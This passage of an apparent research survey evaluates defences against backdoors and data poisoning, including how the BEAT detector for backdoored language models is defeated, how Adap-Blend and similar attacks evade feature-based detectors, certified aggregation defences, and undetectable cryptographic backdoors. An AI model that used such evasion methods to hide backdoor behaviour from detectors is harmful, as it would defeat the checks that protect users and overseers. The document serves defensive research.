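Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) did the same for backdoors in deep networks in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Detectors such as activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned and clean images form separate groups in a network's internal features. This held for many attacks, because a network can learn that a patch means "airplane" without processing a patched frog like a real airplane, so the patched images form their own group.

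The researchers asked whether a backdoor has to leave this signal. They gave some of the triggered images their correct labels, so that the trigger alone no longer determined the label and the network had to weigh it against the rest of the image. They also used weaker triggers in training than at test time, which made the poisoned images' features more varied and recovered some of the attack strength lost by labelling some images correctly.

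Adap-Blend, one of the resulting attacks, needed 150 mislabelled images on CIFAR-10 (0.3% of the training set) and another 150 triggered images with correct labels. The attacks planted working backdoors and evaded existing detectors that rely on poisoned and clean images separating in the model's feature space. Backdoors therefore don't always produce this separation, though a detector might still find some other trace of the same poison.

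### What the 58% count leaves open

About 58% of the defence papers in the November 2025 audit consider an adaptive attacker. The share is about 55% at AI conferences (roughly 73 of the 133 papers on the auditors' list) and 67% at security conferences (roughly 32 of 48). If security conferences had the same share as AI conferences, about six fewer of their papers would consider an adaptive attacker.

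The audit's introduction nevertheless claims that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know them. This contradicts the audit's own count of 58%, which its conclusion repeats. The auditors may have had a stricter kind of test in mind, but they don't define one, so the count is the better figure to quote.

However, we can learn little about the quality of the tests from a count of papers. A paper with one quick variation on an old attack counts the same as one that reports months of serious attempts. The count also doesn't show whether the attacks worked without the defence.

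Authors usually attack their own defence. They know it better than anyone, which should help them find its weak points. But a successful attack can keep the paper from being published, so they have a reason to stop looking after a few failed attempts. Readers rarely learn how many attack designs the authors tried or how long they spent on each.

A defence that passes an adaptive test still needs the ordinary tests. The auditors warn that a defence which copes with the worst case may not cope with simple ones. BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack in the comparison, had an attack success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100 against a defence that looks for mutually compatible groups of training images.

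### BEAT and its secret probe

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually full set of tests of its own defence, BEAT. BEAT protects people who use a language model through an API and can't see its weights. It looks for backdoors that make the model answer harmful requests when a trigger is present.

In BEAT, the defender keeps a harmful request, called the probe, that the model reliably refuses. When a user sends a request, the defender attaches it to the probe, samples the start of the model's answer ten times, and compares these openings with the model's usual refusals of the probe alone. The model still refuses if the user's request is ordinary, but a request containing the trigger switches off its safety training and the refusals disappear. BEAT's average AUROC was 99.6% over a range of attacks and models.

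The signal is therefore the trigger's effect on the probe. Yi and colleagues tried several ways to remove or weaken this signal on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| What the attacker does | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 99.8 |
| Trains the model to refuse the defender's probe even with the trigger | 42.6 |
| Makes answers to triggered requests open with a refusal | 47.4 |
| Tells the model in the request to open with a refusal | 88.6 |
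| Uses a sentence structure as the trigger | 93.7 |
| Makes the trigger work only for one class of harmful requests | 99.7 |
| Spreads the harmful answer over two turns | 99.9 |

The first two changes reduced BEAT's performance to about chance or below. Both failures appear in an appendix. The main text's section on adaptive attacks covers only sentence-structure triggers and low poison rates, which BEAT handled well, and the conclusion calls the defence resistant to adaptive attacks "to a large extent".

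Some of the failed attacks were never likely to succeed. To restrict the trigger to one class of requests, the researchers made it work only when the request also contained the word "key". BEAT attaches the whole request to the probe, so the combined text contained both the trigger and the word. The backdoor therefore activated, and the signal remained.

Another of their tests illustrates the fourth step. They penalised the backdoored model for answering triggered requests differently from a clean model and varied the strength of the penalty.

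| Strength of the penalty | ASR (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 99.7 |
| 1 | 27 | 98.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 92.7 |
| 100 | 15 | 80.0 |

This attacker can become harder to detect only by giving up most of the attack's success. The table is far more informative than a single failed attempt because it shows this trade-off. But it covers only one way of hiding the signal, and the attack that used the known probe shows that other ways can work much better.

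### Can the probe stay secret?

Yi and colleagues reply that the attack on the probe is unrealistic. They argue that an attacker can't know which probe the defender uses, because there are endless possible probes and the defender can hide the chosen one "as a key" and change it at random.

Cryptographers judge such claims by a rule usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs (1883). A system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and its users must be able to change the key easily. A secret method fails this test because a defender whose method leaks has to invent a new one. BEAT's code is public and only its probe has to stay hidden, so the probe has the right form for a key.

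Changing the probe also seems to reduce detection performance very little. The researchers normally choose the candidate probe that the model refuses most consistently. When they used the least consistent one instead, AUROC on the three kinds of trigger was still between 98.5% and 100%.

However, a key must be hard to guess, and the one in the experiments wasn't. It came from a pool of ten requests taken from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests, and an attacker could prepare the model for the whole collection. Defenders who write their own probes would avoid this problem, but the published scores weren't obtained that way.

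The key must also stay hidden in use. BEAT sends the probe to the suspect model every time it checks a request. In the paper's threat model, the attacker built that model and offers it through an API on a cloud platform. If the attacker can read incoming requests, each check reveals the key. An attacker who can also update the model can then prepare it for the probes they have seen. The key is much safer if the platform keeps requests private.

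It is also unclear whether the attacker needs to know the exact probe. A model trained to refuse one probe when the trigger is present might learn to refuse other probes too. The researchers do not report training the attack on one set of probes and testing BEAT with another, so the claim that a new probe restores the defence is plausible but unproven.

The researchers countered the second successful attack by changing a setting. BEAT normally reads the first ten tokens of an answer, and reading 50 raised AUROC from 47.4% to 96.1%. A defender can make this change after the attacker has released the model, which is an advantage of defences that work while the model is in use. But she has to notice the problem first, and an attack that evades the detector sets off no alarm. An attacker who foresaw the change could also make the opening refusal longer. The change may have another drawback, since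 detection of ordinary triggers slowly got worse in the researchers' other experiments when BEAT read more than ten tokens.

### Two self-tests of image defences

The next two defences protect image classifiers during training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called TR, which adds a small side branch to the network, encourages the branch to learn the backdoor, and deletes the branch after training. The method relies on a simple branch learning a trigger faster than it learns what objects look like.

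*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CGD, a defence that uses a public CLIP model to find images that don't match their labels, which should catch dirty-label poison. CGD also looks for images that the suspect network learns unusually well, which should catch clean-label poison. It then trains the network to unlearn the suspicious images.

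Both teams tested attackers who know the defence but can't interfere once training begins. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Attacker's aim or method | ASR on the attacker's stand-in (%) | ASR after ordinary training (%) | ASR with the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR | Make the poison slow to learn | 99.99 | – | 0 |
| TR | Keep the side branch from learning it | 99.84 | – | 0.01 |
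| TR | Make its features resemble clean ones | 80.84 | – | 1.90 |
| CGD | Hide random parts of a clean-label trigger | – | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| CGD | Make that trigger fainter | – | 91.1 | 1.7 |
| CGD | Do both | – | 95.9 | 2.4 |
| CGD | Mix two classes in an image and label it as a third, for one source class | – | 85.0 | 0.3 |
| CGD | The same, for all source classes | – | 77.7 | 1.2 |

The missing figures for TR matter more than the low ones in the last column. Zhu and colleagues optimised the poison together with a stand-in network, and the first column of scores seems to come from that network. In the first test it reached only 88.2% clean accuracy after ten passes through the data, while their ordinary poisoned ResNet-18 models reached about 94%. When they trained a new network with TR on the same poison, the attack failed.

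Their explanation is that the optimised triggers don't carry over well to a network trained from new random weights. If so, the attack might also have failed on a new network *without* TR. They report no such control, so we can't tell whether TR stopped the attack or the attack would have failed anyway. The second test slightly favours TR, because the new network's side branch still picked up the poisoned images early in training, so the poison must have contained something that a network could learn. But this doesn't show how well the attack would have done without TR.

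An attacker could learn more from the ordinary tests of TR. In these, Zhu and colleagues varied the size of the side branch on CIFAR-10, using the WaNet and Input-aware attacks.

| Side branch | ASR, WaNet (%) | ASR, Input-aware (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 81.7 | 86.3 |
| Two blocks (default) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Three blocks | 80.4 | 65.2 |

Only one of the three branch sizes worked against these attacks, which date from 2020 and 2021. An attacker who knows about TR might look for triggers that are slightly harder for the default branch to learn. The researchers suggest adjusting the branch when new attacks appear, but a real defender can't measure the attack success rate to find the right size. They also name more complex triggers as a possible problem for future work.

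Xu and colleagues ran the control that TR's tests lack, and their attacks clearly worked without the defence. It is less certain that the attacks removed the signal CGD looks for, which is a mismatch between image and label. For the image-mixing attack, they explain that CLIP may confuse the two classes in the picture but still detects that the label names a third, so the mismatch remained. The clean-label attacks are a fairer test, since CLIP has no mismatch to detect when the label is correct, and the random changes make the trigger harder to learn. Some of that poison passed the first stage of the defence, but it carried too little of the trigger to maintain the backdoor.

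CGD's weakest result was against BPP, a non-adaptive attack that kept an ASR of 100% on SVHN. CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly on that dataset, which has ten classes of house-number digits. CGD's first signal is nearly useless on data that CLIP classifies this poorly. An attacker who knows the defence could look for victims with such data, and an ASR of a few per cent on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure that risk.

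An attacker who foresees the defence might also tamper with the CLIP model. Xu and colleagues tested CGD with backdoored CLIP models, including one with the same trigger and target as the poisoned data. CGD still reduced the ASR to 0.6% or less. But they used only the simple BadNets patch, which the second signal can detect without CLIP.

### Adaptive attacks that a benchmark stores

The clean-label attack on CGD uses random masking taken from Qi and colleagues' work on a different kind of defence. Reusing published ideas is sensible, but an attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular defence, so an attack that was adaptive in one paper may not be adaptive in the next.

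BackdoorBench includes Adap-Blend, published in 2023, as one of its 20 attacks. Adap-Blend is adaptive against activation clustering. Despite its name, it isn't adaptive against a 2026 defence based on how fast the loss falls, because its designers couldn't have known about that defence. Researchers developing the new defence, however, can download Adap-Blend and adjust their method until it stops the attack.

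Wu and colleagues describe the field as an arms race in which more advanced attacks quickly break the assumptions behind each new defence. A stored collection of attacks can't include those that haven't been designed yet. Adap-Blend is still a useful minimum test, since a new feature-based detector that fails against it has repeated a known mistake, but passing it doesn't replace the test recommended in the audit.

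A contest can come closer to testing a defence against attackers who know it, because participants respond to a particular target, as they did in the 2022 track for hard-to-detect backdoors. Researchers could test a new defence the same way by publishing its code and inviting outsiders to submit poisoned data.

### What carries over from adversarial examples

Researchers have more experience with adaptive tests of defences against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters at test time to fool a finished model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading AI conferences. Their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers, but the paper's attacks got round all 13.

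This result shows that a paper can include an adaptive test and still be wrong about its defence, so the 58% figure calls for caution. The team chose the 13 defences for their teaching value, so the result isn't an estimate of how often such tests fail.

Much of their advice also applies to poisoning. A tester should attack the whole defence instead of one component, and should focus on the part that provides the protection. Simple attacks are often better, because the tester can see why they fail. The attack's objective should also match the real goal. TR's first test, for example, made the poison slow for a stand-in model to learn, which is only indirectly related to whether a backdoor survives the defence.

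The search itself is much harder to copy for poisoning. A tester attacking a finished model can change an image, check the output and repeat this a thousand times in minutes, but testing one change to the poison in a dataset normally means retraining the victim model and running the defence. Xu and colleagues' timings on CIFAR-10 give an idea of how long this takes.

| Defence | One complete run | 1,000 runs in sequence |
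|---|---|---|
| CGD | 1,154 seconds | 13 days |
| DBD (starts by learning from images without their labels) | 26,971 seconds | 312 days |

Those figures cover only one run per attempt, although ASR can vary widely between runs. Attackers and testers therefore optimise the poison on a stand-in and run the full process only a few times. This makes a failed attack weaker evidence for a defence than it would be with adversarial examples, since the attack may have failed because the stand-in was a poor match for the full process rather than because the defence is strong.

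The computation needed for these tests depends on the kind of defence. For a method that repairs finished models, testers can train one backdoored model and run the repair on it many times. BEAT's attackers needed only five passes over about 150 fine-tuning examples, so a much longer search would have been practical. For defences that change training from scratch, testers could start with small networks or frozen features and save the full runs for the most promising attacks. They should then report how many full runs they made, because readers can't tell from "we tried an adaptive attack" whether there were three or three hundred.

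A real attacker faces the same costs and often has only one chance to release the poison, but can test designs privately until the budget runs out and needs only one that works.

### Tests by outsiders

Tests by outsiders, who have no stake in a defence's success, would be the best check on self-tests, but they are rare for recent poisoning defences. The auditors write that they re-tested defences against "adaptive, stealthy attacks", but their five attacks were standard ones, and none was built against a particular defence in the comparison. They also left out Adap-Blend and a newer attack, Grond, although they describe Grond as hard to notice in pixels, features and weights. Their results show how defences cope with unfamiliar datasets and networks, not how they cope with attackers who know them.

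The 2024 test by Yan and colleagues, described earlier, is a partial exception. Backdoors trained unusually hard or unusually gently escaped detectors that other teams had built. The attacker used only general knowledge of how detectors work, whereas a stronger test would have designed a separate attack for each detector.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent precedent, although it doesn't study poisoning. It tested 12 defences meant to stop language models from obeying harmful requests or instructions hidden in their input. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. These attackers could query a finished model repeatedly, so the figures don't carry over to poisoning. A comparable study of poisoning defences would need far more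 computing time for each attempt, and a team willing to use that time to test other people's methods.

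## Proofs in place of tests

Some defences come with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given prediction. The proof holds however the attacker chose the poison, so it covers adaptive attackers, even those who know all the training data. These defences reduce accuracy and require more computation, and the proofs available so far cover only small attacks.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

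The standard example comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Their method, DPA, has three steps.

1. The defender assigns each training sample to one of $k$ parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a sample into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$.
2. She trains a separate model on each part.
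3. Each model votes on a new input, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

The hash must depend only on the sample itself. If the defender assigned samples to parts in turn, one extra sample at the start would push all the others into different parts and could affect every model. Training must also be deterministic, so that a model changes only when its part does. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples in each part and fix the random seeds.

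Inserting or deleting one sample then changes one part and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class $c$ to a rival $c'$, and the gap between them shrinks by two. After $r$ changes, the count is at worst $n_c - r$ against $n_{c'} + r$. The number of changes that the prediction is certain to survive is therefore

$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\,(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}_{c'<c})}{2} \right\rfloor$$

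where $\mathbb{1}_{c'<c}$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose that 150 of 250 models vote "airplane", 80 vote "bird" and 20 vote for other classes. After 35 insertions or deletions, the worst case is a tie between "airplane" and "bird" at 115 votes each. The prediction therefore survives 35 changes if "airplane" wins ties and 34 if it doesn't. This holds for any inserted samples, including images optimised against these 250 models.

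Altering a sample counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and adds the new one, possibly to another. A budget of 35 therefore covers only 17 altered images. With the pixel-sum hash, changing only an image's label leaves the image in the same part, so the change can affect only one model, but it still counts as two changes under the general theorem.

In practice, the defender sees only the training set that may contain poison, but the argument works in both directions. If the gap on that set allows 35 changes, and the clean set differs from it by at most 35, then models trained on the clean set would have made the same prediction. This also holds for an input with a trigger. The prediction may still be wrong if the trigger fools models trained on clean data, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) assumes this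 does not happen.

### How small the budgets are

Thirty-five changes are 0.07% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Experiments often poison 1%, or 500 images. Altering 500 images in place counts as 1,000 changes, two per image. To certify a prediction against 1,000 changes, DPA needs a lead of about 2,000 votes, and so at least 2,000 models, each trained on at most 25 images. When Levine and Feizi used 1,000 models, the individual models averaged 23% accuracy and the ensemble reached 45%.

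Their main results use fewer models on the harder datasets. The fourth column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly and for which the proof covers that many changes.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without poison (%) | Changes at 50% certified accuracy | Share of the training set (%) |
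|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9 | 448 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4 | 509 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2 | 9 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7 | 5 | 0.01 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2 | 20 | 0.05 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9 | 4 | 0.01 |

On MNIST, the certified budget comes close to the usual 1%, because a model can learn something about digits from 20 to 50 examples. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble of 50 models is about 23 points less accurate than an ordinary PreAct-ResNet18, although the ensemble's older network design may explain part of the gap.

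The budgets are even smaller relative to a web-scale attack. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of replacing about 200,000 LAION-400M images at $1,000. Each replacement removes one image and adds another, making 400,000 changes in total, so DPA would need at least 800,000 models.

An attack that exceeds the certified budget may still fail, because the proof assumes that each poisoned sample is enough to corrupt a whole model. Real attacks are probably much less efficient.

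Guarantees are much larger against attackers who can change only labels. In a variant of DPA, every model learns features from all the images without labels, then uses the labels in its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89% without poison, and certified accuracy was 50% against 392 changed labels.

### Getting more from the same votes

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which splits the data into $kd$ small parts and gives each part to $d$ of $kd$ models, so each model still trains on about $1/k$ of the data. A poisoned sample reaches a fixed group of $d$ models, some of which may already vote for the attacker's class. The attacker gains no votes from those models, so the proof can allow more changes to the data.

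The next table shows certified accuracy, which Wang and colleagues call the certified fraction.

| Dataset | $k$ | Changes allowed | DPA (%) | Finite Aggregation (%) | Models trained (DPA / Finite Aggregation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 400 | 61.8 | 64.3 | 1,200 / 38,400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 50 / 1,600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 50 / 1,600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20 | 34.0 | 37.6 | 250 / 4,000 |
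| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 50 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 250 / 4,000 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 10 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 50 / 1,600 |

Finite Aggregation adds up to four points here but trains 16 or 32 times as many models. The choice of $k$ matters more. Against 20 changes to the CIFAR-10 training set, DPA certifies 34% of images with 250 models and 19% with 50, but the larger ensemble is 14 points less accurate when the training data isn't poisoned.

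*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses votes that DPA wastes. After the first vote, all the models choose again between the top two classes. If 15 of the 20 models that voted for other classes prefer "airplane" to "bird", the example above becomes 165 to 85, and that round survives 40 changes instead of 35. The full certificate can be lower, because the attacker might also change which classes reach the second round.

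Run-off voting raised the certified accuracy of Finite Aggregation by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on GTSRB. A version with more heavily trained base models beat Finite Aggregation by up to 27 points. These are the largest gains, so typical ones are smaller.

DPA also assumes that one wrong label is enough to flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the individual models to replace this assumption with a tighter bound. If every model in the example needed at least two changed labels to switch its vote, the prediction would survive 71 changed labels instead of 35. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the voting argument to networks of linked data, where it still works as long as the part each item is assigned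 to doesn't depend on any other item.

### Certifying ordinary training

Most developers train one model on all their data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies this kind of training by calculating a region that contains every set of weights the attacker could cause. If all the models in that region give an input the same label, no poison allowed under the threat model can change that label.

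A simplified example shows how the region grows. Suppose a training step averages the gradients of 100 samples, each limited to between −1 and 1, and the attacker can replace two samples. The average can then shift by at most 0.04. With a step size of 0.1, the weight is uncertain by 0.004 in either direction. At the next step, the clean samples' gradients are uncertain too, because they depend on the weight. The bounds have to cover every combination of possible weights and gradients, so they can become much wider than the range of weights an attacker could produce.

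The method is therefore sound but incomplete, meaning that every certificate it issues is correct but it may fail to certify a safe prediction. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general method that is both sound and complete for standard, unmodified training. Mixed-integer programming is a form of exact optimisation whose computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the problem, so exact certification may be hard to achieve for networks as large as those in the attack benchmarks.

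Other proofs cover attackers who do more than edit a fixed dataset. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies predictions when an attacker makes limited changes to both the training data and the test input. It combines random noise on the input with either DPA or DP-SGD, a training method that limits each sample's influence and adds noise. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers attackers who watch a model learn and adjust their later poison.

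### Why certified accuracy and ASR need separate leaderboards

A certificate gives a lower bound on accuracy under the worst attack, and an actual attack gives an upper bound, so the two figures can't be ranked against each other as scores. DPA with 250 models classifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without poison and certifies 34.0% against 20 changes to the training set. The worst attack of that size therefore leaves between 34.0% and 55.8% of the images correctly classified. An attack that left 50% correct would narrow the range to between 34.0% and 50%.

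The attacker's task also differs. Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the whole budget against each test image separately, with different poison each time, whereas a backdoor experiment normally uses one poisoned dataset for all test images. Wang and colleagues compared the two rules in only one case, with a budget of a single change, and found a difference of less than one percentage point. The difference could be larger for bigger budgets.

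Finally, certified accuracy counts ordinary mistakes against the defence, while attack success rate (ASR) counts only the outcome that the attacker wants. A model that is right 70% of the time and cannot be influenced by any attacker has a certified accuracy of 70%. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, its ASR would be about 3%. A fine-tuning defence with an ASR of 1% and no proof has no certified accuracy, but it may still work well. A single ranking would treat these results as if they were on the same scale.

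### Backdoors that no practical test can find

DPA protects people who train their own models. Someone who buys a finished model has to trust the trainer or look for a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that such a search can be hopeless. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly.

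The proofs assume that the trainer is malicious and that certain cryptographic problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. The proofs cover two kinds of buyer.

| | Buyer can only query the model | Buyer sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random features |
| Hard problem | Forging digital signatures | Certain lattice problems, or finding a hidden pattern in random data |
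| What nobody can do without the key | Find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one |
| After seeing triggered inputs | Still can't make new ones | Can trigger any input |

When the buyer can only query the model, the trainer adds a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest. If it is, the circuit overrides the model's answer. Only the key holder can produce a valid signature. The circuit is not designed to be hidden from someone who reads the network.

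When the buyer has full access, the trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. No efficient test can distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, but they contain a hidden pattern that serves as the key. The proof doesn't cover deep networks whose layers are all trained by gradient descent, which include most of the models in this field's benchmarks.

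It also has little bearing on attackers who can only edit data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in this strict sense, because detectors based on a network's features can find traces of them. Adap-Blend evades particular detectors of this kind, but that is much weaker than a proof that poison can evade all of them.

The result implies that if half the models in a detection contest had these backdoors and the rest were clean models of the same kind, every practical detector would have an AUROC of about 50%. A perfect score on TrojAI models is evidence about the backdoors that NIST planted, but no collection of models can show that a detector would find every backdoor.

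Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either. The researchers proved that a trainer can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. A buyer would probably become suspicious when fine-tuning had no effect, but the backdoor would still be there.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to know whether a backdoor exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random $u$ and asks the program for $x + u$, $y - u$, and the sum of those two answers. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so the majority result over many values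 of $u$ is almost certainly correct, even though the user never finds out which inputs were faulty.

The same idea works for a model whose correct output is close to a linear function of $n$ inputs. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input she cares about, runs the model on them, and uses a straight-line fit to the two outputs to estimate the output at her input. She repeats this and takes the median estimate. Each point looks like an ordinary random input, so the attacker can't corrupt the outputs at many such points without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

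The proofs require two conditions:

- The suspect model must be accurate on average. The defender can check this with a modest number of correctly labelled samples.
- The true labels must be close to a function of a suitable known type, and the attacker must not control them. The proofs cover linear functions, polynomials, and functions of yes-or-no inputs that consist of a limited number of strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees. They also require a known distribution of inputs, such as a uniform one.

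Even then, the model may have to be very accurate. In the basic linear method, its usual error must be at most $\delta/20n$ for the repaired answer to have an error of about $\delta$. With $n = 1{,}000$ inputs, the model's error must be about 20,000 times smaller than the repaired answer's. A second linear method reduces this gap if the noise in the true labels is harmless. The guarantee is also only that the repaired answer is essentially the one a clean model would have given, which can still be wrong.

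Image classifiers don't obviously meet the second condition, since nobody knows a simple formula for recognising an airplane in a photograph. Averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of the input requires less knowledge of the true labels, and the 2022 paper proves that this can neutralise small triggers. But the defender has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input. A malicious trainer who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger or corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one.
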